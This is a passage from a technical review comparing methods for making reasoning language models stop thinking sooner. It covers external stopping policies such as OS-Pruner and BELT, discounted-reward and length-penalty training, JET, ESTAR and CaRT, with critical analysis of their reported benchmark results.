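| Full reasoning | 71.4%, 4,823 | 84.4%, 2,468 | 73.8%, 1,951 |
| Correctness classifier | 70.8%, 4,272 | 83.9%, 2,417 | 73.5%, 1,900 |
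| Answer Convergence | 70.2%, 4,185 | 83.2%, 2,321 | 73.0%, 1,881 |
| FlashThink | 69.8%, 3,719 | 82.9%, 2,181 | 73.0%, 1,818 |
| OS-Pruner | 71.1%, 3,671 | 82.7%, 2,189 | 71.2%, 1,045 |

The paper gives inconsistent results for the DeepSeek model on MATH-500. In the text, length falls by 52.8% and accuracy rises by 2.7 points. In the main results table, length falls by 61%, from 3,377 tokens to 1,325, and accuracy rises by 0.7 points. The figures in the text match a policy trained with half the penalty per token. The averages above use the table.

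These averages also combine different policies, because Ehab and colleagues report the setting with the best combined score for accuracy and length for each method and benchmark. For the DeepSeek model, OS-Pruner's results use a length penalty of 0.00005 on GSM8K, 0.0001 on MATH-500 and zero on AIME. A developer who doesn't know how hard the next question will be can't switch penalties in this way. With a penalty of 0.00005 on every benchmark, the same model averages 69.8% with 2,834 tokens.

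Comparing methods at the same length is more informative. On AIME, at about 9,010 tokens, the DeepSeek model scored 46.6% with OS-Pruner and 43.6% with the correctness classifier. At about 5,630 tokens, GPT-OSS-20B scored 66.0% with OS-Pruner and 63.5% with the classifier. Both methods use the same architecture, so the difference comes from what the policy learned to do. This is good evidence against using a threshold on predicted correctness to decide when to stop.

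OS-Pruner's lead over FlashThink is much smaller on GPT-OSS-20B. It is slightly ahead on the combined score, but FlashThink has slightly higher average accuracy and uses slightly fewer tokens. On MATH-500, the two can achieve almost the same results, with OS-Pruner at 91.7% and 916 tokens and FlashThink at 91.9% and 915. OS-Pruner does better on AIME, scoring 64.1% with 5,265 tokens, compared with FlashThink's 63.9% with 5,426. FlashThink also uses a fixed threshold, so a threshold need not hurt performance much if the classifier behind it is good enough. However, these token counts exclude the computation used to run FlashThink's second model.

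With DRPO-7B, the setting with the best combined score lowered accuracy on AIME from 44.4% to 36.9% as the number of tokens fell by more than half. With no penalty for further reasoning, OS-Pruner cut the average length by about 12% and kept average accuracy at 73.8%, so even a model trained for brevity produced some reasoning it didn't need.

The way the model gives its answer affects all of these results. Ehab and colleagues let it write only a final answer after the reasoning stops. The DeepSeek model often finishes its working in the answer, so this restriction limits it to 77.4% on MATH-500 even with full reasoning. When they let it write freely, it scored 91.8% with full reasoning and 88.5% with OS-Pruner set to apply no penalty for further reasoning. OS-Pruner's apparent gain in accuracy on MATH-500 thus becomes a loss of about three points. It still used fewer tokens than the correctness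 classifier to reach 88.5% (2,360 compared with 2,741).

A model that can write freely may also move its reasoning into the answer. On AIME, at the highest penalty for reasoning, the DeepSeek model wrote 3,601 tokens of reasoning and then 5,220 tokens of answer, so the total fell by only 14%. GPT-OSS-20B mostly gave just the answer, and its results changed little. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found signs of further reasoning after early exits in almost half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers and almost none of gpt-oss-20b's.

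### BELT and the reuse of one predictor

An OS-Pruner policy is trained for one per-token penalty, so a developer who wants a different balance between accuracy and token use may have to train another. Ni and colleagues propose BELT (belief-based termination), which first learns to predict what will happen to the answer and only then uses the penalty to decide whether to stop.

Its four predictions are Now (the current answer is right), End (the answer at the natural end of the trace is right), Later (the answer at some later checkpoint, or at the end, is right) and Same (the current answer matches the one at the end).

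In the earlier example, a trace reaches 12, which is correct, but later changes to 15 and stays there. At the checkpoint with 12, the label for Now is 1 and the other three are 0, which means the answer is correct but further reasoning will replace it with a wrong one.

To get the labels, Ni and colleagues recorded about 31,000 traces from Qwen3-1.7B on 3,918 mathematics questions and made the model answer after every fourth block of reasoning. End also depends on what counts as the answer from full reasoning, and Ni and colleagues had to ask for a final answer when a trace ended without a readable one. The training label of LearnStop, a method in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), depends on what counts as that answer too.

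The predictor is a classifier with about 16 million parameters that takes activations from a middle layer of the language model as input. Training gives equal weight to its four predictions. It does not use the token price, because a higher price makes a long trace less worthwhile but does not change the trace's chance of ending with the right answer.

The next step fits a linear policy for each price:

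```
π = σ( w·x + b )
```

Here x contains the four predictions and the length of the trace so far, w contains a weight for each, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. Ni and colleagues fit the five weights and b on recorded traces from 160 questions, maximizing the same expected reward that OS-Pruner uses. The fitting needs only an ordinary processor.

None of the four predictions equals the continuation value, which depends on the penalty for further reasoning and on the policy's future decisions. The Later prediction comes close, but it counts any right answer that appears, including one the policy would not stop at. The linear policy can therefore only approximate the optimal rule.

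Ni and colleagues also tried replacing the four probabilities with the 768 internal numbers from which the predictor calculates them. They tried fitting the policy just once as well, and then moving a threshold on its score to suit each price. They give an example in which moving the threshold cannot work:

| Checkpoint | Accuracy lost by stopping | Tokens saved | Net value at λ = 0.001 | Net value at λ = 0.02 |
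|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.05 | 1 | −0.049 | −0.03 |
| Y | 0.20 | 20 | −0.18 | +0.20 |

A policy fitted at the lower price scores X higher than Y. At the higher price, the policy should stop only at Y, but no threshold on the old score selects Y without X. In the experiments on new mathematics benchmarks, refitting the policy that used the four probabilities raised the saving from 36% to 49% if the user accepted a loss of two points in accuracy. Refitting made little difference with the 768 numbers, so Ni and colleagues recommend using those with a single fit and a movable threshold.

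Reusing the predictor saves a lot of training. Training the predictor for OLMo-3-7B-Think took about 10 GPU-hours. Ni and colleagues estimate that OS-Pruner would need about 107 GPU-hours for one price and 534 for five. These figures exclude the compute used to generate the traces, which both methods need.

### Savings and variation between training runs

On five mathematics benchmarks outside its training sources, BELT saved 41% of tokens with Qwen3-1.7B and 51% with OLMo-3-7B-Think without lowering average accuracy. The table compares the recommended version of BELT with OS-Pruner policies trained at five penalty levels. Each figure is the average saving over three training runs, followed by the standard deviation.

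| Accuracy given up | Qwen3: BELT | Qwen3: OS-Pruner | OLMo-3: BELT | OLMo-3: OS-Pruner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% ± 1.5 | 25.9% ± 22.5 | 51.2% ± 3.0 | 45.9% ± 0.6 |
| 1 point | 46.0% ± 0.6 | 45.2% ± 1.7 | 54.1% ± 3.0 | 49.9% ± 0.3 |
| 2 points | 49.8% ± 0.6 | 50.7% ± 2.0 | 56.5% ± 3.2 | 53.7% ± 0.5 |

The largest gap, 15 points on Qwen3, reflects a difference in reliability more than in typical savings. OS-Pruner's average and standard deviation there match what three runs would give if one saved nothing and the other two saved about 39%. If the user accepts a one-point loss, the two methods are practically equal on Qwen3. BELT saves more on OLMo-3, but its runs vary more there than OS-Pruner's.

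BELT has a clearer advantage when OS-Pruner must also use one trained policy with an adjustable threshold for every penalty on further reasoning. In that setting, OS-Pruner saved 36.9% on Qwen3 and 47.5% on OLMo-3 with a one-point loss. This supports the claim that a predictor trained without such a penalty is easier to reuse.

Ni and colleagues reimplemented OS-Pruner from its published description because its code wasn't public, and they tested the methods only on questions with whole-number answers. They also read the savings in the table from each method's accuracy-cost frontier on the test questions, so they chose the settings using the test results. When they instead chose settings on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, BELT's savings without loss of accuracy changed by less than a point, while OS-Pruner's changed by about five points on the new benchmarks with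 Qwen3.

A developer would have to choose the setting beforehand. When Ni and colleagues did this for Qwen3, allowing a one-point loss in accuracy, the recommended version of BELT saved 41–44% of tokens on mathematics questions. On the new benchmarks, one of the three OS-Pruner runs exceeded that limit.

Ni and colleagues also used the OLMo-3 predictor, trained only on mathematics, to control how long a model thinks before each move in two text games. In ALFWorld, a game of household tasks, thinking raises the success rate from 4.5% to 33.6%. The best version of BELT saved 20% of tokens there without reducing success. With 134 games, the standard error of that saving is about 19 points, so the true saving could be close to zero.

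In ScienceWorld, a game of simple science tasks, BELT saved 85% of tokens with no loss in score. But the model scored 21.4 out of 100 with all its thinking and at least 25 with half or more of it removed. Almost any rule that stops early would do well here, so the result is little evidence that BELT stops at the right moment.

### What predictions about the future add

Ni and colleagues tested the objection to thresholds most directly by giving the stopping rule different information while keeping the predictor the same. The table shows Qwen3's average reward on the new mathematics benchmarks.

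| Information used | λ = 0.000002 | λ = 0.00001 | λ = 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, with a threshold | 0.710 | 0.674 | 0.474 |
| Now compared with End | 0.731 | 0.694 | 0.579 |
| Now and length | 0.744 | 0.705 | 0.554 |
| Now, Same and length | 0.745 | 0.707 | 0.581 |
| All four and length | 0.745 | 0.707 | 0.585 |

Comparing Now with End means stopping when the current answer is at least nearly as likely to be right as the final one would be. This simple look-ahead rule beats the threshold on Now at every token penalty. At the highest penalty, the gain of 0.105 equals 10.5 percentage points of accuracy or 2,100 tokens per question. A threshold on correctness alone therefore does much worse in practice, though by far less than the factor of 50 in the two-state example.

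Adding only the length of the trace to Now recovers much of that loss, giving almost the same reward as all four predictions at the low and middle token prices. The predictions about the future matter more when tokens are expensive, adding 0.032 to the reward. They also help a user who wants to keep accuracy within one point of full reasoning. Within that limit, the policy saved 44% of tokens with all four predictions and length, compared with 32% with Now and length.

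Most of the extra saving comes from the Same label. The policy saved 41% with Now, Same and length. Learn-to-Stop uses only Same, but the label serves a different purpose when combined with Now. If the answer is unlikely to change, finishing the trace will probably add nothing, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Adding Later to the other three predictions helped less. It raised the saving by under one point at the same accuracy limit, and at some prices it slightly lowered the average reward. Part of the reason may be that the predictor has difficulty predicting future outcomes within a single trace. It is good at separating checkpoints of the same question by whether the current answer is right or will stay the same, but its predictions for End and Later mainly separate one question from another. They can identify a promising question without identifying the best point in the trace to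 stop.

The weights in the linear policy follow a similar pattern. At low prices, the policy depends mostly on length. As the price rises, Same counts more in favor of stopping and End more in favor of continuing, while the weight on Now stays small. But the predictions for Now and Same are very strongly correlated, as are those for End and Later, so the weights can't show how important each one is by itself.

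The case for predicting the future is weaker on coding problems. Ni and colleagues applied the Qwen3 policies trained on mathematics to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, again allowing a one-point loss in accuracy. On problems from before August 2024, the policy using Now and length saved 47.0% of tokens, and stopping every trace at the same checkpoint saved 46.8%. The policy using all four predictions and length saved only 42.9%. On the newer problems, it saved 61.2%, compared with 54.7% for the policy using Now and length.

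## The view that the model should learn to stop from a discounted reward

OS-Pruner and BELT leave the language model unchanged and add a separate policy that interrupts it. Another approach retrains the model to end its reasoning sooner. A reasoning model already writes a marker when it moves from reasoning to answering, and training can change when it writes that marker. After training, the model needs no classifier, trial answers or threshold.

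Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, train models on a discounted reward:

```
R = γ^K · r + f
```

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, K is the number of reasoning tokens, and f is a separate reward for correct formatting. With γ = 0.9999, the reward for a right answer is 0.90 after 1,000 reasoning tokens and 0.61 after 5,000. The reward contains no rule about where to stop. The model samples several answers to each question, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

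### Accuracy first, then length

Let p be the probability that a policy answers correctly, L the average length of its successful traces, H the maximum length, and ε = 1 − γ. Ayoub and colleagues show that the expected discounted reward is

```
J = p · (1 − ε·(L − 1)) + remainder
|remainder| ≤ ½ · (H − 1)(H − 2) · ε²
```

With a limit of 4,096 tokens and ε = 0.0000005, the remainder is at most about 0.000002, so the first term is practically exact.

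In that term, ε multiplies the length but not the accuracy. As γ approaches 1, any difference in accuracy outweighs the difference in length, so length matters only between equally accurate policies. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every γ from some point up to 1. Ayoub and colleagues prove that every such policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful traces on average.

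Their proof that such a policy exists assumes a finite set of policies. The difference in discounted reward between any two policies is a polynomial in γ, so their order can change only finitely many times as γ increases toward 1. Since there are finitely many pairs, the ranking of all the policies stays fixed once γ is close enough to 1.

When there are infinitely many policies to choose from, there may be no single policy that stays best as γ approaches 1. Suppose a model is always right with 1,000 tokens, and can use 500·d fewer tokens by giving up d² in accuracy, for any d between 0 and 1. When ε = 1 − γ is small, the best choice of d is about 250ε, so even the slightest discount makes the best policy give up a little accuracy.

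The theorem requires a finite set of policies, but a language model's weights vary continuously, so infinitely many policies are available in training. Ayoub and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to the model in use, when it always writes the most likely next token. A finite vocabulary and a length limit allow only finitely many such policies. But training improves randomly sampled answers, so the theorem doesn't cover the training objective.

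How close γ must be to 1 depends on the accuracy and length of the alternatives. If a model could be right 90% of the time with 1,000 tokens or 89% of the time with 500, discounting favors the more accurate option as long as 1 − γ is below about 0.000022. If the shorter option is right 89.99% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.0000002. Ayoub and colleagues also derive a general bound, but it tightens extremely fast as the number of states grows, and every text the model could write is a state. In practice they find γ by trial, lowering it from 1 until training accuracy starts to drop.

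The theorem supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that, up to a point, shorter reasoning does not reduce accuracy. Length only breaks ties between equally accurate policies, and two versions of a language model seldom have exactly the same accuracy. If the most accurate policy also reasons the longest, it is the Blackwell-optimal one, and choosing it does not shorten the reasoning.

### Discounting compared with a token price

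For a right answer, γ^K is close to 1 − (1 − γ)·K while (1 − γ)·K is small. A discount therefore acts like a token price of λ = 1 − γ. The two methods treat wrong answers differently:

```
discount:     p − λ · p·L_right
token price:  p − λ · [ p·L_right + (1 − p)·L_wrong ]
```

Under discounting, a wrong answer earns zero whether the model wrote 100 tokens or 10,000, so only a penalty per token rewards giving up early. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly and use 2,000 tokens when they are right. When they are wrong, one uses 2,000 tokens and the other 12,000. Their average discounted rewards are the same, but with a penalty of 0.00001 per token, the second model's average reward is 0.04 lower.

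The difference also affects single decisions. Suppose the current answer has a 4% chance of being right and another 1,000 tokens would raise that to 5%. With γ = 0.9999, continuing is worth 0.045 and stopping is worth 0.04, so the policy continues. With λ = 0.0001, continuing subtracts 0.1 for a gain of 0.01, so it stops. One can read γ^K as the chance of getting through K tokens when each one carries a small risk of ending the process with no reward, so a model that can't find the answer loses no expected reward by continuing.

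Ayoub and colleagues state that a small penalty per step is equivalent to discounting in their setting. They cite a textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas instead of giving a proof. The equivalence holds approximately for policies that always succeed, but not for policies that sometimes fail. If the penalty per token is small enough, the best policy in a finite set still puts accuracy first, as it does under discounting, but it breaks ties by minimizing the average length of all traces, including failed ones. That tie-breaker is better for questions the model cannot answer correctly.

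### The training recipe and its results

Ayoub and colleagues discount only the reasoning tokens and only the reward for correctness. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 point. The model sometimes left out required tags or shortened the answer itself, for example by dropping zeros from a long whole number.

A discount can also push a model to stop so early that it loses the ability to reason. To slow the change, training can include a penalty on the distance between the model's token probabilities and those of a reference copy. Replacing the copy with the current model at intervals lets the model change a lot over many small steps.

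Shorter answers also give the model less text to learn from. Where this mattered, they adjusted the number of attempts per question so that both methods trained on similar amounts of text. They tuned the other settings without a discount, then chose the discount that gave the shortest answers among those whose training accuracy at least matched the undiscounted run's.

The table gives accuracy and average response length on the test questions. Minerva and Olympiad are sets of harder science and mathematics problems.

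| Model | Benchmark | No discount | Discount | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 91.1%, 218 | 91.1%, 170 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 64.8%, 491 | 64.6%, 385 | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 80.9%, 125 | 81.1%, 109 | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | MATH | 24.5%, 328 | 24.8%, 258 | 22% |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0%, 1,134 | 61.0%, 716 | 37% |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0%, 1,264 | 19.3%, 800 | 37% |
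| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5%, 554 | 29.9%, 318 | 43% |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9%, 1,060 | 35.7%, 708 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0%, 737 | 59.5%, 582 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0%, 891 | 10.7%, 700 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Minerva | 27.2%, 522 | 27.4%, 437 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Olympiad | 35.1%, 798 | 34.8%, 684 | 14% |

The results for GSM8K and MATH are the most reliable, because each figure averages three training runs. Accuracy on these two benchmarks changes by less than 0.3 points. The accuracy gains on the competition problems are less certain. For example, Phi-4's gain of 5.3 points on AIME 2025 amounts to fewer than two of the test's 30 questions.

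These four are ordinary instruction-tuned models with answers of about 100 to 1,000 tokens. The table therefore provides little evidence about the long traces that make stopping a problem. Ayoub and colleagues varied the discount on one reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, but only on GSM8K. Larger discounts shortened its responses further and sometimes lowered accuracy.

### Why such a small discount has any effect

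In that experiment, 1 − γ ranged from 0.0000001 to 0.0000005. At the lowest value, saving 1,000 tokens is worth 0.0001, or a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy. The lowest positive penalty Ehab and colleagues used for OS-Pruner was ten times higher. Surprisingly, even a reward this weak changes a model's behavior.

The likely explanation is the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each one a score relative to the rest:

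```
score_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R + δ)
```

The small constant δ prevents division by zero. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the gap between their rewards makes up nearly all of the standard deviation, and a difference of 50 tokens changes a score by only about 0.00001. If all the answers are right, their rewards differ only because of length, so the standard deviation is tiny and dividing by it magnifies the differences. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this amplification as a general distortion in GRPO.

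Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *APR* that a length penalty's coefficient cancels in such a group if δ is small enough, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The table uses their formula, with discounts of the size Ayoub and colleagues used, to score a right answer that is 50 tokens shorter than average. It assumes a group where every answer is right and the lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens.

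| Normalization | 1 − γ = 0.0000001 | 1 − γ = 0.0000005 |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.00000001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| δ = 0.000001 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| δ = 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| No division | 0.000005 | 0.000025 |

Normalization can raise the effect of the discount by a factor of 10,000 or more, which would explain why the training works. If normalization canceled the coefficient completely, every discount would shorten answers equally, but in the Qwen3-1.7B experiment their length varied with γ. A fairly large δ would be consistent with both the success of the training and the variation in length.

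This is an inference, because Ayoub and colleagues don't state how they normalized their rewards. They could check it by retraining without the division, which Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists as an option in the software they used. They could also train with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which every answer is right. If the discount works through those groups, it should have almost no effect under DAPO.

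If this explanation is right, the trained model doesn't maximize the discounted reward in the theorem. The pressure to be brief falls mostly on questions the model already answers reliably, while correctness dominates on the rest. That may be better than penalizing length equally on every question, although nobody designed it that way. But *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that when nearly every answer in a group is right, a right answer of above-average length can get a negative score, and training then makes that answer less likely.

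The two ways of penalizing length differ when every answer in a group is wrong. With discounting, all the answers get zero for correctness, so length has no effect, but with a per-token penalty, the shortest wrong answer gets the highest score. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves, for a different kind of small extra reward, that the coefficient cancels out when every attempt in a group fails. By the same reasoning, even a very small per-token penalty could strongly train a model to fail quickly.

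### Earlier length penalties and the risk of collapse

Discounting followed a series of length penalties, most of them from 2025. *DLER* (2025) describes their general form as a reward for correctness plus a term for length, and includes the simple version in which an answer past a fixed limit gets no reward. Kimi k1.5 and a method by Arora and Zanette compared lengths within each group of answers. L1, by Aggarwal and Welleck, trained models to keep to a stated length. ALP penalized length more on questions the model usually got right.

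Chang and colleagues tested seven released 1.5-billion-parameter models of this kind under the same conditions. The models used 20–53% fewer tokens than the original DeepSeek model, and all had higher average accuracy. Some of the accuracy gain probably came from the test's limit of 8,192 tokens. The original model often hit the limit before giving an answer, and in 23% of those cases the right answer was already in its reasoning.

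Length penalties can also ruin a model. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with 11 rewards under otherwise identical settings. The table shows some results after 1,200 training steps (1,000 for the reward based only on correctness).

| Reward | MATH-500: accuracy, tokens | AIME 2025: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8%, 5,553 | 30.0% |
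| Correctness only | 88.8%, 4,091 | 33.3% |
| Token price on every answer | 68.0%, 561 | 0.0% |
| GRPO-LEAD | 55.8%, 1,005 | 10.0% |
| Bonus for short right answers | 84.4%, 2,255 | 10.0% |
| ACOER | 88.4%, 2,134 | 36.7% |

The penalty per token in the third row was about 0.00004, within the range used for OS-Pruner. OS-Pruner's training can change only the model's stopping point, while training here can also change how the model reasons. After 400 steps, the model in this run had not yet collapsed. It scored 86.8% with 3,279 tokens, so stopping training there would have produced a usable model.

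A bonus for short correct answers, with no length term for wrong ones, preserved accuracy better on MATH-500. But accuracy fell from 30% to 10% on AIME and from 55% to 33% on OlympiadBench. In a second run with a different random seed, accuracy on MATH-500 collapsed to 59.6%.

Lee and colleagues blame most of the collapses on the length term for wrong answers. To test this, they added such a term at three strengths, and all three runs collapsed. However, their printed formula penalizes a wrong answer more when it is short, which should have encouraged longer wrong answers. Unless the formula is a misprint, these runs don't support their explanation. They also describe scores that grow without limit when wrong answers have nearly equal lengths, but in a group of 16 no normalized score can exceed about 3.9. Normalization is still harmful because it gives trivial differences in length the same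 weight as the difference between right and wrong.

GRPO-LEAD is the most relevant case for discounting. It rewards a right answer of K tokens with e^(−K/8192), a discount of about 0.00012 per token, and gives a wrong answer −1 at any length. Training with it also collapsed, so applying the length penalty only to right answers isn't enough to prevent collapse. Ayoub and colleagues used far weaker discounts, at least in their GSM8K experiment, and kept the model close to a reference copy. Lee and colleagues list no such constraint among their settings. Either difference could explain why training collapsed for Lee and colleagues but not for Ayoub and colleagues.

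ACOER, Lee and colleagues' method, adjusts the weight on brevity during training. It rewards brevity only in right answers, comparing each answer's length with a moving average for recent right answers. The weight grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and shrinks by 5% if accuracy has dropped by more than two points. In one training run, ACOER cut tokens on MATH-500 by 62%. Training on correctness alone had cut them by 26%, so not all of the saving comes from the length reward.

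### ESTAR and JET

With a general length reward, the model has to discover by chance where it could have stopped. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, argue that this rarely happens. They sampled 500 answers to one mathematics problem from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and found almost none shorter than 1,000 tokens, so training has few short answers to reinforce.

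JET (Just-Enough Thinking) creates short training examples from the model's own reasoning. The model first writes complete traces. JET cuts these at several points, adds a sentence saying that there is enough information to answer, and has the model finish from there. Training uses both the full and the shortened versions. Because the model wrote the reasoning before the cut, the short examples resemble what it would normally write. Wrong answers get no length reward, and right answers get a larger one the closer their length is to that of the shortest right answer to the same question.

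On five mathematics benchmarks, JET shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's responses by 19–31% and raised average accuracy from 74.5% to 75.2%. It shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses by 40–49% on the four harder benchmarks, and average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 63.3%. On GSM8K, the smaller model's responses grew by 29%, from 468 tokens to 605, while accuracy rose by almost eight points.

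The gains in accuracy aren't evidence that stopping sooner helps. Ordinary DAPO training without JET's shortened traces brought the larger model to 76.0%, slightly above JET, and the smaller one to 61.1%. JET mostly makes the output shorter. It reduced length by 26% and 30% on average across the benchmarks, compared with 7% and 2% for DAPO alone.

ESTAR (Early-Stopping for Token-Aware Reasoning) trains the model to mark possible stopping points in its reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ESTAR*, build it in three stages:

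1. They train a small classifier on the model's token probabilities to predict whether stopping now would give the same answer as the full trace.
2. They insert a stop signal into recorded traces after sentences where the provisional answer already matches the final one, and train the model to write such signals itself.
3. They apply reinforcement learning. At each stop signal the program asks for an answer, and it cuts the trace at the first signal where the answer is right. Half of the reward is for accuracy, a quarter for stopping early and a quarter for format.

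When the model is in use, a stop signal ends the reasoning only if the classifier scores it at least 0.9. The table shows accuracy and token counts for Qwen3-8B. USMLE and JAMA are sets of medical questions.

| Method | USMLE | JAMA | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 78.1%, 2,732 | 57.8%, 2,634 | 94.0%, 3,962 | 70.0%, 9,871 |
| Length penalty | 76.6%, 1,325 | 55.4%, 1,872 | 92.4%, 3,190 | 66.7%, 7,324 |
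| Classifier alone | 76.8%, 549 | 56.6%, 419 | 93.2%, 2,019 | 66.7%, 3,045 |
| Classifier and stop signals | 77.1%, 645 | 57.2%, 689 | 93.4%, 2,401 | 66.7%, 3,413 |
| ESTAR | 77.1%, 388 | 56.1%, 352 | 93.8%, 635 | 70.0%, 3,788 |

Averaged over the four benchmarks, ESTAR used 73% fewer tokens than GRPO and was 0.7 points less accurate. The classifier alone accounts for most of the reduction in tokens. On AIME, it used fewer tokens than the full method but answered one fewer question correctly. Reinforcement learning made the largest difference on MATH-500, where it cut length from 2,401 tokens to 635. But Wang and colleagues made the training data for the stop signals from MATH-500, so this benchmark isn't an independent test.

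ESTAR only partly supports the idea that a model can learn to stop by itself, because a separate classifier can override any stop. Like discounting and JET, ESTAR rewards early stopping only when the answer is right, so none of the three rewards the model for abandoning a hopeless question.

### Better stopping or terser writing

A retrained model can save tokens by reaching its answer in fewer tokens or by stopping sooner, and average length doesn't distinguish the two. An external policy such as OS-Pruner can only stop the model sooner, so its savings are easier to interpret.

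Chang and colleagues separate the two by finding the sentence in which the model's final answer first appears. In the original 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, about 40% of the reasoning came after that sentence. In five models trained with length penalties, the share was 20–28%, so those models had learned to stop sooner after reaching their answer, though still not promptly.

They had also become terser. DLER's model wrote 52% fewer tokens than the original. For every 100 tokens the original wrote, about 60 came before the answer and 40 after. DLER's model wrote about 48, with 37 before and 11 after. By this estimate, more than 40% of the reduction came from shorter reasoning before the answer. The estimate is rough because Chang and colleagues measured the shares only in traces that ended on their own.

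Their own method, APR, penalizes only the tokens after the answer first appears, and only when the answer is right. It reduced the share of tokens after the answer to 14% and total length by 53%. The same calculation suggests that the reasoning before the answer also shrank by about a third, although the reward never penalized it, so a reward aimed at stopping can also change how a model reasons.

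Where the token savings come from may not matter to a user who only wants an answer that uses few tokens, but it matters more to someone who reads the trace to check the answer. Lee and colleagues warn that concise output can hide fragile reasoning. Training for brevity can also leave unnecessary tokens, as OS-Pruner's savings on DRPO-7B showed.

ACOER's results by difficulty are some evidence that a retrained model adapts how much it writes to the question. On MATH-500, ACOER cut tokens by 79% on the easiest problems and 53% on the hardest. However, accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, so the model stops too soon on some of them.

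Retraining also builds one balance between accuracy and length into the model's weights, and some reward-trained agents ignore penalties that change from task to task. A small experiment in Singh's *Interoception* suggests that training on a reward can also remove a model's existing response to time limits. Singh gave Qwen3-4B arithmetic puzzles with limits of up to 40 seconds and told it how much time was left after each block of reasoning. Before training, the model solved 15% of the puzzles and took longer when it had more time, with a correlation of 0.79 between the limit and the time of its answer.

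Training on correctness alone raised accuracy to 55% and reduced the correlation to −0.01. With a reward that shrank for late right answers, accuracy was 41% and the correlation was 0.16. Like discounting, that reward doesn't distinguish early wrong answers from late ones, because both get zero. A separate bonus for answering within the limit brought the correlation back to 0.90, but accuracy dropped to 17%. This is minor evidence, from a course report on one small model with a simulated clock.

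## The view that stopping is learned from contrasting cases and written reasons

A model trained on a reward has to learn on its own which features of a situation make it right to stop. Liu and colleagues, who presented CaRT (Counterfactuals and Reasoning for Termination) at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, try to teach this with pairs of nearly identical conversations. The model should stop in one and continue in the other, and each comes with a written reason for the decision.

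### The shortcut in ordinary training examples

The simplest method is to collect conversations that led to a right answer and train the model to stop where they stopped. But in medical diagnosis, a conversation is usually long by the time the doctor has asked enough questions. A model can fit these examples by stopping when a conversation is long, or when the last reply sounds confident, without checking for the facts that settle the diagnosis.

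Liu and colleagues illustrate this with three medical conversations, plotting how often different versions of Qwen2.5-3B stopped after each reply. The untrained model rarely stopped. After ordinary fine-tuning, it stopped more often the longer the conversation went on, whatever the patient had said. A version trained on contrasting pairs stopped mostly at the replies that sharply raised the chance of a right diagnosis. Adding written reasons made the stopping rate change less abruptly from reply to reply.

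Stopping without enough evidence is a problem beyond these three conversations, which are only an illustration. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write user documentation, cites both CaRT's finding and SeekBench's finding that in 76.5% of runs, search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence.

### Building a pair

For the medical task, Liu and colleagues start from exam questions that ask for a diagnosis. They build each pair as follows:

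1. One language model plays a doctor and another plays a patient who knows the case description.
2. After each reply, Llama-3.1-8B diagnoses the patient 50 times from the conversation so far. The share of right diagnoses is the success rate at that checkpoint.
3. They look for a question and reply that raise the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. The conversation up to that reply gets the label "terminate".
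4. They remove that last exchange and have GPT-4o ask something else, repeating this until the success rate is below 30%. The new version gets the label "continue".
5. GPT-4o reads each conversation with its label and writes a reason for the decision, which goes before the label in the training example.

The project page from Liu and colleagues gives a simplified example. A patient reports chest pain, trouble breathing, nausea and tingling arms. In the first version, the doctor asks about stress, and the patient describes episodes of a racing heart and a terror of dying, which points to a panic attack. In the second, the doctor asks about respiratory disease in the family, and there is none. The model should stop in the first version and continue in the second.

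Both versions have the same number of exchanges, so a rule that only counts exchanges gets exactly one of them right. With 50 diagnoses per checkpoint, a 50-point jump is also far too large to be sampling noise.

The full training set weakens this control. The pairs supplied about 1,950 conversations, half with each label. Liu and colleagues then added earlier checkpoints labeled "continue" until that label made up 80% of the 4,780 examples. About three quarters of the "continue" examples are therefore ordinary earlier checkpoints, which are probably shorter than the "terminate" examples. So length still predicts the label to some extent, though a model that relies on it will do worse on the pairs.

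The method also needs one decisive reply. In the main test set, only 51 of 261 conversations had a reply that raised success by 50 points. In the others, the evidence built up more gradually or never became that strong. CaRT's training pairs include no examples of where to stop in such conversations.

### The mathematics version

For mathematics, Liu and colleagues used 2,000 problems and full reasoning traces from Qwen3-1.7B. They split each trace into episodes wherever the model changed its approach, and sampled ten checkpoints. They labeled a checkpoint "terminate" if answering there succeeded more often than continuing, and "continue" otherwise.

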